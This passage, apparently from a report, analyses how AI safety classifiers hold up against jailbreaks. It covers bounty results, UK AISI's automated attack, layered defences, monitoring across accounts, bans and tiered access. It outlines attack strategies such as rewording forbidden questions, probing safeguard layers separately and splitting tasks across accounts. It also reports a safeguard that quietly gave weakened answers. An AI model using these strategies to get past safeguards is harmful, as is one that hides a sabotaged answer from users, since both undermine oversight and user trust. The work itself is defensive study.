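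Anthropic recruited its first outside attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. About 800 people applied, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of them based on experience, free time and ethical judgement. The group included professors, professional red-teamers and keen beginners. Over two months, 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks.

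Participants tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype filter for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They got ten forbidden questions and a description of how the system worked. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak answered. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers were detailed enough, and try once more. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

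None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports combined.

The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrated the totals against the hours some participants reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have been too high.

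The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they sounded innocent, or got the model to write such long answers that some of the text was bound to match the rubric. The researchers sent a sample of the participants' queries to a version of Claude with no safety training, and it gave a detailed enough answer to only about 16% of them. Many of the queries were presumably so different from the forbidden questions that a good answer no longer contained the forbidden information. Claude with its usual training answered about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it further to 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped far more than the model's own refusals did.

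The questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest one, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. A test that requires all ten answers therefore depends heavily on the hardest question, and a developer could make a filter look stronger by including one question that hardly anybody can get answered.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's results to estimate how much the filter would hinder a multi-step project. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If only detailed answers were useful, an attacker would complete a ten-step project 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The researchers call their model illustrative, and it assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker stuck on one step could keep trying.

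### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a later version that covered only chemical weapons. Participants faced eight levels, each with a forbidden question, and had to pass each level to reach the next. Anthropic counted 13,960 users, who had more than 800,000 chats and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more. Its main results cover only the 339 people who passed the first level. They had over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

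Nobody passed all eight levels of the contest in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some of the other questions. The other two participants also got all eight answers, but neither did so with one strategy that met the contest's rules.

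Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners $55,000. All four won after the offer, but they had also had more time by then, so the money may not be why they succeeded.

Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them as soon as it saw an attack working. However, the grader put participants at a disadvantage by mistakenly refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, though Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% would have had a different result if the grader had run again.

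The prototype was probably harder to beat than the version in the demonstration, because it was strict enough to refuse nearly half of ordinary traffic, but the two red-team results are weak evidence of this. Nobody fully beat the prototype in 4,720 hours of work. If both versions had been equally easy to beat, with one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours, there would still have been about a 28% chance of finding none in the prototype.

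### Four designs compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results from bounty campaigns against four Anthropic systems. The oldest was their own version of the 2025 design. Each campaign used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

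| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Attacks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| January 2026 system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

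Red-teamers reported that the four attacks that got every answer from the older design took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 system and found only one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest find against any other system.

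These counts are small. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all four were equally robust and every attempt had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour would arise 4% to 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but weak evidence about which of them is best. If the January 2026 system were as vulnerable as the cascade, its red-teamers would still have found at most one vulnerability about half the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence too, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced none about a third of the time.

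The number of attempts is also a rough measure of effort. Participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour on the January 2026 system, so scripts were probably common. Someone who automates trivial variations can add thousands of attempts without searching any harder, which makes the filter look more robust.

Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. Before testing the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice material should have made attacks easier to find. But the lower pay for partial attacks may have discouraged people from reporting a jailbreak that answered only six questions, even though it would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

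The earlier campaigns had somewhat lower top rewards. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older design in the comparison guarded the same model, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it was tested in the same campaign.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the cascade in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't name the experts, though they thank UK AISI, the US government's CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system. They mention no similar finding for the January 2026 system, but they don't say whether the same experts attacked it.

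Bounty participants had therefore missed flaws that a more skilled team could find, despite a large reward and over half a million attempts. The clean result for the January 2026 system comes from the same kind of programme, with about a third as many attempts.

### UK AISI's times and its automated attack

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) measured progress by how long his team at UK AISI took to find a universal jailbreak. The team needed about 10 minutes for one model, using a public attack it already knew, and over seven hours for another model released six months later. The team had still broken every model it had tested.

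Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the attackers as much as on the model, and his team had two years of practice. A beginner might need weeks for what took these experts seven hours, or might never manage it. The team also improved over time, so the growth in its times probably understates how much harder the best-defended model had become. But Davies chose these two models to show how much some safeguards had improved, and they don't represent the whole industry. Some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes to break, and others took about five hours.

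The time needed to break a model varied most by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes this to companies spending money on separate classifiers or extra training for a few subjects. Greater intelligence alone doesn't seem to make models much more robust. In data from a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a graduate-level science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

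These times come from a talk in December 2025, so they don't cover Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's 2026 models.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries. Both companies confirmed the result.

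The low price doesn't include the months UK AISI spent developing the attack. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. UK AISI has withheld the code and some of the details so that others can't easily reproduce it. It also points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who may have smaller budgets and less time.

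The test accounts were also exempt from bans. Repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries triggered a flag and the developer banned each account after 100 flags. The attacker would need about 3,300 accounts, and opening them without attracting attention could cost far more than $330. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

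The result still matters because a program can send 660,000 queries, which is close to the number of attempts in Anthropic's entire bounty campaign against its older design. A person sending one query a minute without sleeping would need over a year to send that many, but a developer can't assume that an attack is impractical because it would exhaust a human.

UK AISI identifies Anthropic's system as the one that withstood over 3,700 hours of human attack with only one full success, a record that matches the 2025 public demonstration. The attack may not work as well, or as cheaply, on later designs. Both companies have since developed specific countermeasures, which UK AISI is helping to test.

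### Tests of Claude Fable 5

In the weeks before Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of cyber capabilities. This is notable because UK AISI had broken every model it had tested by the time it published its automated attack in February. But Anthropic reports only the testers' combined hours, so we can't tell how long the most skilled of them had. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

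One of two claims of success after the release came from a researcher who shared apparently forbidden answers. According to Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said a wider review of recent usage found no evidence of anyone getting around its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Only Anthropic can check its usage records, and reviewers can find only the misuse they recognise.

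Amazon made the other claim, which led to the model's suspension. Jacobs notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could invest another $20 billion. Amazon had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to look safe, so its report is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival. But the report showed only a narrow bypass. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

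Anthropic then opened a new HackerOne programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic's announcement mentions no reward and no fixed set of questions. Such a programme can collect jailbreaks that people happen to find, but it can't produce a success rate or effort estimate like those from the earlier campaigns.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a large automated test of three Claude models, conducted outside Anthropic. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the attack software he used. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults to malicious software. Five judge models from different companies read each apparent success, which counted only if at least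 four agreed that the answer was harmful.

All three models faced the same two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker kept revising its prompts in response to the target's answers. In the other, it rewrote each request once to sound more persuasive and got no feedback. The table combines the results of both attacks, except where noted.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
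| Attempts that succeeded | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success of repeated revision | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of a single persuasive version | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success on cybersecurity requests | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Most of the categories, such as insults, fraud and psychological manipulation, are outside the scope of the cyber and biology classifiers that this test might have challenged. Success in those categories mainly measures the model's trained refusals, so the overall rates don't show that Anthropic's filters got much worse between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

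The table's cybersecurity category comes closest to testing Anthropic's filters. Only 4 of about 1,450 attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 17 against Fable 5.1, compared with 134 against Opus 4.8. This fits Davies's finding that companies can protect a few subjects far better than the rest.

However, the test can't establish that classifiers caused the difference. Franco says he didn't model production safeguards such as output filters, but he reached the models through a hosted service, and Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to the two Fable models. Some of the empty replies may therefore have been classifier blocks, which the published rates don't separate from the models' own refusals.

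Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so a stronger attacker may explain some of its higher success rate. He considers the direction of the difference more reliable than its size. Nobody did a large-scale check of the judges' decisions by hand. The strictest judge confirmed 20% of the apparent successes, and the most lenient confirmed about 67%. When all five judges had to agree, Fable 5.1's success rate fell to 4.1% and Fable 5's to 0.8%.

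Franco's attacker also tested older ways of disguising requests, such as codes and stock role-play scripts, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These methods succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each model.

### Results for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's published results for its 2026 models are harder to compare with Anthropic's because the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *Path to Astra* mainly measure how often the models themselves refuse. GPT-6 Astra's much higher refusal rate suggests that it is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show how many hours an expert would need to get past Astra's classifiers.

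The outside evidence concerns older models, so it is not a good guide to a 2026 system with new classifiers. Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, found and reported several attacks, and helped the company fix them. UK AISI's automated attack later beat GPT-5's input classifier, but the test excluded account bans, which are among a production system's other safeguards.

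### What a bounty can miss

Anthropic paid for the bounty campaigns, chose the questions and set the standard for success. It has a commercial interest in good results, although it published the 2025 failure and the footnote about the cascade. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, because the questions are secret and the systems have changed.

The participants are people willing to report what they find. Anthropic screened its first group for ethical judgement, which is sensible when the questions are about weapons, but they may differ from the people the filter has to stop. Someone who already has a universal jailbreak, and could make more than the $35,000 reward by using or selling it, would not take part.

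Rewards also affect which attacks people look for. In the prototype campaign, an answer qualified for payment if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no reason to look for a more powerful attack. Cunningham and colleagues later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the detail. People also decide how long to work based on their chance of winning. If an expert charges $200 an hour and expects to need 300 hours, the work is worth $60,000, so a $35,000 prize isn't worth pursuing even if success is certain. A filter that takes this much work to break would survive the bounty, even though breaking it would be well within a government's budget.

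Other features of a bounty help the attacker. Participants in Anthropic's programmes knew the questions in advance, could get feedback on their answers, and were expected to trigger the filter repeatedly. A criminal would have none of that help and would risk losing their account. The campaigns can therefore overstate how easily an ordinary user would break a filter, while understating what a well-funded team could do.

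All of Anthropic's bounty tests used fixed questions in a chat. An agent that works for hours with tools gives an attacker other ways to hide or divide a task. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such settings.

### Broken, but more expensive

Davies says his team at UK AISI had broken every model it tested. Whether every classifier has also been broken depends on what counts as broken. Attackers got some forbidden information out of even the prototype. But nobody has publicly reported a universal jailbreak of the prototype or the January 2026 system, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026. The prototype was too strict to use. For the other two systems, the experience with the cascade is a good reason to expect that a universal jailbreak exists and that experts would find it with enough effort.

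The evidence that attacks now take more work is also strong, though less precise. UK AISI's best time rose from minutes to hours, and Anthropic's newer designs had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the older one. By both measures, though, attacks were very easy to begin with. At $200 an hour, UK AISI's seven hours would cost $1,400, and the 100 hours for the exchange classifier would cost $20,000. Those sums would deter a curious amateur, who probably lacks the skill anyway, but they are small for a criminal gang that expects to make millions.

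Automation could make attacks cheaper again. If somebody published a tool like UK AISI's, later attackers would pay only for queries and accounts. Developers would have to make queries and accounts more expensive, or keep changing the classifiers so that the tool had to start over.

The extra cost also applies only to the few subjects, such as biological weapons, that developers have paid to protect.

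## Layered defences and monitoring across requests

A team of experts may be able to beat a good classifier for a few thousand dollars. Developers can respond by adding more obstacles and watching for signs that a search for a way past them is in progress. Anthropic accepts that each safeguard on Fable 5 is imperfect, so it combines classifiers with trained refusals, access limits and later analysis of usage records, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

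*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses the common comparison of layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the holes line up. Extra slices therefore give less protection when their holes are in the same places.

### Do the layers fail independently?

Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 5% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they always fail together.

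Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If the filters' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks, the share that both miss is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.43 gives 2.3%, about nine times the 0.25% for independent filters.

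A second filter also raises more false alarms, so the developer has to compare adding one with lowering the first filter's threshold. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one filter caught 95% of harmful exchanges and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. Adding an equally good filter would bring false alarms to at most 0.2%. Lowering the original filter's threshold until it flagged 0.2% would cut its misses from 5% to about 3.2%. Two filters would miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but 2.3% if the correlation were 0.43. At that correlation, the second filter is only a modest improvement over lowering the threshold, and it requires running another filter.

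Layered safety classifiers may well share blind spots, because they often start from similar language models and learn from the same published jailbreaks. Similar overlap has appeared in *N*-version programming, an old method of making software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested the method and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. It also describes a newer experiment, not yet peer-reviewed, with programs written by 12 language models. Combining five of the programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

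Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on AI agents, using 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a check should block. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text.

| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
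| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were less accurate than either judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked much better than pairing it with the other judge. Yang also found that improving a layer doesn't necessarily improve the system. Extra rules about cloud services cut the rule set's misses by 20%, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A developer choosing another layer should therefore look at what it catches that the existing layers don't, and a different kind of mechanism seems a good place to start.

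Nobody in Yang's test adapted their actions to the checks, though. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection about subjects the rules weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use adaptive attacks, and their results are less encouraging. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used a program to search for prompts that got past each safeguard alone, and then past several combinations. None of the four pairs they tested stopped more attacks than the stronger safeguard in that pair did alone.

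Six of the safeguards together let through 57.3% of attacks, which is better than the 64.7% for the best of the six alone but worse than the 47.3% predicted from the separate tests. The seventh safeguard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, let through only 3% by itself, and adding the other six gave no clear benefit. The guard model was much weaker against a different, unfamiliar attack, letting through 19% even though that attack used about a thirtieth of the search budget.

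Part of the explanation is that four of the seven safeguards hardly ever intervened. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set them to flag only 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting they let almost all of the attack prompts through unchanged. Some harmful requests were also easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, and controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model. False refusals still added up across the layers, and the full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

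These safeguards were weaker than the classifiers on a commercial model, so the figures don't show how much Anthropic or OpenAI gains from layering. But they are evidence that a developer can't calculate a system's security by multiplying the miss rates of its parts, and has to measure it by attacking the complete system.

### What a block reveals

An attacker facing several layers would prefer to get past them one at a time. Suppose a system has two layers, and getting past each one takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt, the attacker can get past one layer, keep what worked, and then work on the other, for a total of about 2,000 attempts.

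If every block looks the same, the attacker can't tell when an attempt has beaten one of two layers and failed at the other. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of beating each layer, it has a 1 in a million chance of beating both, so the search takes about a million attempts. With three layers, it would take about a billion attempts, compared with about 3,000 if the attacker could tell which layers each attempt had beaten.

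In this example, hiding the information could raise the number to a million at most. The number falls if the layers share weaknesses, if response times reveal which layer blocked the request, or if the attacker can practise on a similar system. The calculation also assumes that a method of beating one layer still works when combined with a method of beating the other.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, tackled the layers of an open-source pipeline in turn and succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests, although the ready-made attacks they tried had all failed. They advise developers to:

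- make refusals look alike, whether a classifier or the model itself was responsible
- hide differences in timing by running a blocked request through the remaining stages anyway
- keep the safeguard models private, and not release close relatives of them as open models or public moderation services
- build safeguards that differ from any model an attacker can get, for instance by training them on private data.

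Hiding the timing should take little extra computation, because it applies only to blocked requests, which are rare. The advice about private and distinctive models is meant to counter attackers who practise on other systems. When McKenzie and colleagues developed attacks on a substitute pipeline, 33% of the requests still succeeded against the real one. That test somewhat favoured the attacker, since the researchers chose the best attacks by trying them on the target's components. They say this version of the attack wouldn't work against classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it, as many commercial ones do.

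Hiding information from attackers also hides it from customers. Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed which component had blocked a request, which would help an honest programmer find out why an application had stopped working. One of Fable 5's original safeguards, which covered requests for help developing advanced language models, disclosed much less. According to Fortune (2026), the model could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either fulfil a request or openly refuse it.

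The company soon made the safeguard visible. A forum post by frb, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them. Invisible ones can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. That is a real advantage of invisible safeguards, but users who might be getting a sabotaged answer have less reason to trust any answer. Making all refusals look alike harms users much less, because they still know that the system refused.

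Some attackers don't need to know which layer blocked them. For each query, UK AISI's automated attack used only whether the classifier had flagged it. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the search for a jailbreak sets off many flags, even though the finished jailbreak is hard to spot in any single exchange. A developer who looks at flags across many requests has a chance to stop the search before it succeeds.

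### Looking across requests and accounts

Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across requests, such as hundreds of flags on one account in an hour or a long series of nearly identical prompts from twenty accounts. It is a promising second layer because it may fail under different conditions from a classifier. Even if an attacker disguises the meaning of a request, the monitor can still detect the thousands of failed attempts it took to find that disguise.

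Anthropic says it wants to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and prevent them before anyone uses them at scale. This may matter soon, because UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test before the launch.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attackers who split a task across accounts. It works as follows:

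1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system compares the request and its conversation with groups of earlier conversations from all accounts, and adds it to the most similar group or starts a new one.
3. If the request is suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious items in the group.
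4. That model decides whether to allow the request.

The language model in the third step takes a lot of compute to run, but the system rarely calls it, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than usual.

To test the monitor, the researchers built an attack in which an open model gave innocent-looking pieces of hacking tasks to a stronger model. The open model couldn't complete any of the tasks alone, but it completed 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly all attacks that were split up within a single conversation. The new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors did. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

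The simulated traffic had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer on a real service, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, so the 30% figure is likely too high for a service with millions of users.

*Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track the capability a user has built up over several sessions, as well as look for harmful intent. Like the per-user memory described earlier, this works only if the developer can link the sessions to one person.

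*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the developer can't link an attacker's accounts. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one harmless piece of a harmful program. They might belong to three unrelated programmers, or to one attacker who will put the pieces together. If the requests and account details are identical in both cases, no monitor can tell the cases apart.

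A monitor can still use information about how honest people behave. If nearly all honest users who ask for such pieces have established accounts, the developer can block new accounts that ask for them and inconvenience very few people. If many of those users have new accounts, stopping more attacks means blocking more honest users. Sun and colleagues prove that even the first case becomes indefensible when the attacker can keep retrying from fresh accounts. For any fixed, low rate of wrongful blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

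They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks that language models refuse, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. The defences were allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits.

The two studies are compatible. Brown and colleagues' monitor relies on the pieces of an attack resembling each other in ways that ordinary requests don't. Sun and colleagues matched every piece with honest requests for the same thing, so resemblance was little help. An attacker whose project uses only common programming tasks might hide that well, while one who needs a series of unusual answers about a pathogen probably couldn't. Sun and colleagues conclude that protecting against the better-hidden attacker requires something more, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening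 new ones.

### Account bans and rate limits

A ban turns failed attempts into a cost. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and after each failure there is a chance b that the developer bans the account. An account's run ends in either a success or a ban, and the chance that it ends in a success is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

If p is 0.1% and b is 1%, this is about 9%, so the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. The table shows the average number of accounts for other values.

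| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% chance of a ban | 1% chance of a ban | 10% chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Making the filter ten times harder to beat and bans ten times more likely raises the number of accounts needed from 11 to 1,001. The two safeguards therefore strengthen each other, although neither is much use if accounts are almost free. That many accounts would be a minor expense for a criminal gang at $1 each, but at $100 each they would cost more than any of the red-team searches described earlier.

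The example assumes that attempts are independent. Attackers who learn from their failures use what they learned on the next account, so they need fewer accounts than the table shows. Practising elsewhere helps them even more. The substitute-pipeline attack by McKenzie and colleagues needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request. With a 1% chance of a ban after each failure, an account would survive 40 failures about two thirds of the time.

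Rate limits slow down an attacker's search without the developer having to accuse anyone. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to send the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which gives the developer plenty of time to retrain the classifier. An attacker with 100 accounts could send them in about a week. A limit low enough to prevent that would also inconvenience companies whose agents legitimately send thousands of queries a day.

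Attackers can also steal accounts. A stolen account may have years of ordinary use, so it doesn't look new, and the attacker didn't have to pay to open it. If the developer bans it, the rightful owner loses access. Sudden changes in subject, location or volume can reveal a theft, but some honest users change their habits too.

Bans based only on flags would also affect legitimate users. The chemist in the earlier example asked 20 difficult questions a day and had about five blocked by mistake. If each block carried a 1% chance of a ban, the chemist would have an even chance of losing the account within 14 working days. Developers therefore need better evidence than a count of flags, such as a user sending the same request in dozens of slightly different forms. Human review before a permanent ban and a way to appeal would catch some of the remaining mistakes.

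To monitor across requests, the developer must also keep them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require that all traffic be kept for 30 days, including business customers' data and traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it won't use the data to train models or for anything unrelated to safety, will log every time a person looks at it, and will delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

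A business that handles medical records or trade secrets may still not want a copy to exist. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* also warns customers to consider government visibility as well as safety monitoring, because the policy arrived alongside a White House framework for sharing models with the government before release. The framework covers models, not customers' conversations, so the concern is about what could happen later. A longer retention period would increase these risks, while a shorter one would help attackers who spread their requests over several months.

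### Identity checks and tiered access

A developer that knows who its users are can link their accounts, make bans last and give some people more access than others. The clearest example from 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos 5, which, unlike Fable 5, comes without the cybersecurity safeguards and goes only to trusted organisations. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI has similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

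The public benefits from this arrangement too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had considered models of this class so disruptive that it let only a handful of organisations use one. The company could release a strictly filtered public version because the people with the strongest case for the dangerous capabilities had another way to get them. It said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in its early data involved no transfer to a weaker model.

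Tiered access has two weaknesses that more careful filtering wouldn't remove. The first is that it relies on classifiers to separate the public tier from the trusted one. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers could give the public much of what Anthropic meant to reserve for its partners. A developer could avoid this by giving the public a model that lacks those abilities, but then the public would lose the stronger model's help with harmless work.

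The other weakness is that an attacker can target a trusted user. Suppose each trusted organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of its account. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 22%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. Widening access to small laboratories and independent researchers is fairer, but it also creates more accounts worth stealing. Monitoring trusted accounts more closely can reduce the danger, and it should be easier than monitoring the public because the developer knows what kind of work each organisation does.

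Identity checks are hard to do well, as Anthropic found when it couldn't check users' nationality in June 2026. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce users' access and privacy. Someone with an embarrassing medical question, for example, may not want to ask it under their legal name.

### Models with public weights

All of these measures require the model to run on the developer's computers. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, and the developer can't see the requests, ban the user or repair the model. The same would be true if somebody stole the weights of a commercial model.

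According to the summary of Davies's December 2025 talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies himself says he has seen much less progress where attackers can change the weights, because they can remove any guardrails. The 15-fold figure probably understates the difference, since one person can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else to use.

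A company can still put a filter on an open model that it offers as a service, and this will stop misuse of that service. But someone determined enough to look for a jailbreak can download the model and run it without the filter, if they can afford the computers. For open models, any lasting protection has to come from limits on what the model itself can do.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

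Developers can change what a model's weights can do by removing dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak can't extract a fact that the model never learned and can't infer. Unlike a filter, this protection would stay with the model after the weights are released.

A capable model can work out a great deal for itself. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Models of this class did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos 5 for the task and the test used unpublished results. Removing documents about weapons from the training data would probably not remove an ability that comes from general biological reasoning. It would do more against requests for particular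 facts, such as a recipe that few people know.

Someone could also put the missing material back by training an open model on it or including it in the prompt. They would first have to find the material, which is hard for a novice but much easier for a government laboratory.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers, for whom a developer could turn off a filter. The developer could train a separate model for researchers, but at considerable expense. The method works well for subjects where the dangerous facts are few and have little legitimate use, as with some chemical weapons. It works poorly for cybersecurity, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack it.

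### Limiting what an agent can do

Prompt injection allows a different solution, because the attacker usually wants an agent to do something that its user never requested. If an assistant only has to summarise a web page, it doesn't need permission to send email. Hidden instructions on the page may still fool the model, but without that permission they can't make it forward the user's messages.

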